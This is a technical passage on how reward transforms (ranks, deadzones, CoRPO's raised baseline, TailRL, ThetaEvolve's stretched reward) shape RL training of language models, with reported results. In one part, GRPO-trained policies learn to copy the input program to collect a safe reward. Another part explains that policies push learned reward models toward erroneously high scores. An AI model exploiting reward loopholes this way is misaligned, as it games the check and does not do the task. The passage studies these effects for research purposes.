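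*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves a lower bound on the error in such an update. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for the prompt, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound, other things being equal.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this amplification. If a group's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the batch's rewards have one of 0.5, the group's advantages are about 0.02 instead of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference for mathematics problems with an exact pass-or-fail reward. This test changed the scaling of the total reward, so it does not show how scaling affects the balance between components.

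Errors near ties appear to do little harm. Yu proves that if errors become less common as the true difference grows, the average update still favours the better outcomes, and clear differences keep almost their full weight. In a LunarLander experiment, the final return was 262 with correct comparisons and 258 when about a quarter of them were wrong, mostly near ties. When the same share of errors was spread randomly across comparisons, the return dropped to 70.

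But this protection works only when some attempts are clearly better than others. Yu also trained five policies on comparisons by a language model, which judged written descriptions of the landings. At first nearly every attempt crashed, and the model was right about near-tied crashes only 53% of the time. At the end of training, 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% for policies trained on correct comparisons.

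With several reward components, noise in one can also obscure a real difference in another. Suppose the helpfulness scores in a group differ only by noise, while the safety scores reflect real differences. Ranking gives both components the same spread, so if they are uncorrelated, their sum has a correlation of only 0.71 with safety. The correlation would be 1 if the transform mapped the helpfulness differences to zero.

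A deadzone does this for small differences. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND BINARY VERIFIABLE REWARDS*, use one to train software agents that repair code. The main reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, so when every attempt at a task fails, this reward gives no direction. The researchers therefore let the policy itself compare failed attempts in pairs, with the correct repair as a guide, and fit a Bradley–Terry score to its verdicts. They turn these scores into a second reward component:

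1. Standardize the scores of the failed attempts at the same task to get z.
2. Apply the soft deadzone, u = sign(z) · tanh(max(|z| − δ, 0)/τ).
3. Subtract the mean of u over the attempts outside the deadzone, then divide by the largest remaining absolute value.
4. Multiply by 0.15 and add the result to the test reward.

With δ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, a z-score of 0.3 becomes 0, one of 0.6 becomes 0.20, one of 1 becomes 0.76 and one of 2 becomes 0.995. The second component never exceeds 0.15 in size, so a failed attempt always gets less reward than a successful one.

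The next table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Second component | Average (%) | Any of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 45.0 |
| Random values | 30.9 | 42.8 |
| Scores without deadzone or tanh | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| With deadzone only | 32.6 | 44.0 |
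| With deadzone and tanh | 33.2 | 46.6 |

These runs do add two components, and the random values rule out the possibility that just any extra variation would have helped. The evidence for the deadzone itself is weak. The deadzone added 0.6 points to the average, less than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across three evaluations of the full method, and it lowered the other measure.

Applying this deadzone after standardizing also limits its usefulness. Eight evenly spaced scores have the same z-scores whether they span 0.007 or 7, so the deadzone sets only the middle two to zero in both cases and can't recognize a group of near-ties. To do that, the developer has to apply the deadzone to distances in raw units before standardizing, with a width based on how much the score changes when the same response is scored again. This works for components with a stable unit.

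### Absolute level

Ranks and z-scores measure a response against the others in its group, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if the others are worse. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documents this in GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to judge which of two solutions to a problem is correct. A correct verdict earned 0.5 or 1 depending on its confidence, and a wrong one earned −1 or −2.

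In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong verdict with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125 before scaling, and the update made it more likely. In a sample batch from early in training, 18% of responses were wrong but had a positive advantage.

Subtracting the group mean gives a positive advantage to any answer that scores above the group's average, even when every answer in the group is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause this problem or fix it. Using ranks can make it worse, because the best of eight wrong answers then gets the full +1.

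CoRPO prevents the baseline from falling below a threshold for correctness, which is 0 in this experiment:

A = R − max(0, R̄)

The wrong verdict then gets −1 and a worse one gets −2, so severity still counts. Once the group mean rises above 0, the method is the same as GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO (%) | CoRPO (%) |
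|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the type of problem used in training and slightly better on the other type. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalization, but one of the two gains is only 0.2 points. The experiment used a single reward, so it did not test the balance between reward components.

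Whether rewarding the least bad answer is a mistake is also debatable. If every answer is wrong, making the least wrong one more likely can be the first step towards a right one. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so a fixed baseline and an accurate estimate of the mean reward give the same gradient on average. In an individual update, however, CoRPO makes every failed response it has sampled less likely, which shifts probability to responses it hasn't tried. Garg and colleagues suggest that this keeps the policy from settling too early on a few familiar solutions.

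When the reward has several components, the developer can apply the raised baseline to safety alone before adding the others. Then, if every response in a group is unsafe, none gets credit for safety. Subtracting the group mean again in the final standardization would undo this. Unadjusted Bradley–Terry scores don't allow such a fixed threshold.

### The rare excellent response

Sometimes the developer most wants an extreme score. A program that runs ten times as fast as the original can matter more than a hundred programs that run 5% faster. But a rank transform gives the top program the same value whether it is ten times as fast or 5% faster, and a sigmoid may give those two speedups nearly the same value.

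Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do the reverse of squashing. Their method, TailRL, treats a reward between 0 and 1 as a series of levels. For each level t, let p(t) be the probability that a response exceeds it. The average reward is the area under this curve, while TailRL maximizes the area under its logarithm:

J = ∫₀¹ ln p(t) dt

The derivative of ln p is 1/p, so a level that one response in 100 exceeds gets 100 times the weight of a level that all responses exceed. The gradient of J provably combines the gradients of best-of-k performance for every k, each with weight 1/k. TailRL thus suits a system that will generate many responses and keep the best.

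In a finite group, each level has one unit of credit, which the responses that exceed it share equally. After sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, with r₀ = 0 and ω₀ = 0, the weights are

ωᵢ = ωᵢ₋₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/(G − i + 1)

The advantage is the weight ω minus its group mean. For the raw helpfulness scores of the shared batch, ω is 0.19 for F, 0.34 for G and 8.04 for H. The gap between H and G is 51 times the gap between G and F, compared with 26 times for the raw scores, so TailRL would make H's scoring error even more damaging. Rescaling the scores to the range from 0 to 1 would not change these ratios.

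Keeping the size of differences works much better when extreme rewards are real. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and equal to the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input unchanged reliably gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster.

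Policies trained with GRPO, and with a related method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, learned to copy the input program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts per problem was on average no faster than the original. The TailRL policy reached an average reward of 2.92 in training, and its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. It also produced more incorrect programs. Copying did not maximize the average reward, so the other two methods had stopped improving before they learned to exploit the rare fast programs.

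TailRL's advantage depended on how rare success was. In a maze task, it clearly outperformed GRPO when the starting policy found a shortest path as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts, but the difference narrowed when success was more common. On a task of clicking the right part of a screenshot, TailRL did about as well as the related method when each had one attempt, but with 8 attempts it matched the success rate that the related method reached with 1,024. These experiments all applied TailRL to a single total reward, so none tested balance between components.

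Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, stretch the differences among good results in another way. Their system trains a language model to improve programs that search for solutions to open mathematical problems. On one problem, useful scores run only from about 0.90 to 0.96. The developer sets a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and the reward becomes

3 · [clip((s − L)/(U − L), 0, 1)]^α

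where s is the score. With bounds of 0.90 and 0.96 and α = 3, scores of 0.94 and 0.95 become 0.89 and 1.74. The difference of 0.01 has grown to 0.85. The same difference between 0.91 and 0.92 grows only to 0.10, because the exponent favours progress near the top.

With α = 1, the stretching matters under GRPO only when some programs in a group fail, as with the adaptive range in *Frontis-MA1*. Failed programs here get fixed penalties between −0.1 and −0.4.

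The settings have to suit the model. On a problem where lower scores are better, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average best score of 1.677 without training, 1.654 with α = 3 and wide bounds, and 1.641 with α = 1 and narrower bounds. Wang and colleagues think α = 3 was too high for a model that never got near the best-known scores, but the two training runs differed in all three settings. Wang and colleagues recommend α = 1 and a narrow range as the safer default. The experiments optimized one mathematical score at a time, so they did not test balance between reward components.

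### Which transform loses what

The table compares the transforms before any further standardization within the group, apart from the last row.

| Transform | Severity of failures | Rare disaster | Near-ties | Absolute level | Exceptional responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks in a group | Lost | Favours the risky option | Enlarged | Lost | Lost |
| Reference quantile | Lost below the reference's worst | Usually favours the risky option | Enlarged if reference scores are close | Only relative to the reference | Lost above the reference's best |
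| Sigmoid, tanh | Lost far below the centre | Favours the risky option | Stay small | Kept if the centre has a fixed meaning | Lost far above the centre |
| Log-sigmoid | Kept | Favours the safe option | Stay small | Kept if the reference level has a fixed meaning | Lost |
| Clipping | Lost below the floor | Favours the risky option if the floor is high | Stay small | Kept between fixed limits | Lost above the ceiling |
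| Group standardization | Kept within a group, lost between groups | Can favour the risky option | Enlarged | Lost | Kept within a group, up to a limit |

GRPO's final standardization can add the faults in the last row to any of the others.

### Error or information

Whether to limit an outlier depends mainly on where the score comes from. A learned reward model can give an extreme score to any text unlike its training data. Training the policy makes erroneously high scores more common because it reinforces text that scores high. An extremely high learned score is therefore suspect, especially if it conflicts with another component, as it does with safety for H. Training doesn't make erroneously low scores more common, since the policy moves away from text that receives them.

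Extreme scores from a language-model judge aren't always informative either. When Yu asked a judge to score 2,046 descriptions of landings from 0 to 10, it gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0. It gave equal scores to about half of the pairs it should have distinguished. The judge was right 66% of the time when it compared descriptions directly, but only 55% of the time when its scores were used to compare them, with ties counting as half right.

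Even a tiny improvement can be real when the evaluator is exact, whereas a difference of 0.0001 between a reward model's scores would be meaningless. ThetaEvolve's best arrangement of 26 circles in a square beat that of AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, by about 0.0001 in the sum of the radii.

Measurements in physical units can still contain errors. A program may seem fast because the computer was less busy when it ran, and a method that emphasizes the highest rewards would reinforce that program anyway. Ramasubramanian and colleagues avoided this by measuring runtime in a simulator. On an ordinary computer, a developer can time the fastest programs again and use the median. Similarly, a developer can check an extreme score from a learned reward model by scoring the response with a second, independently trained model. If the second score isn't extreme, the first was probably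 an error. This check can miss errors, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.
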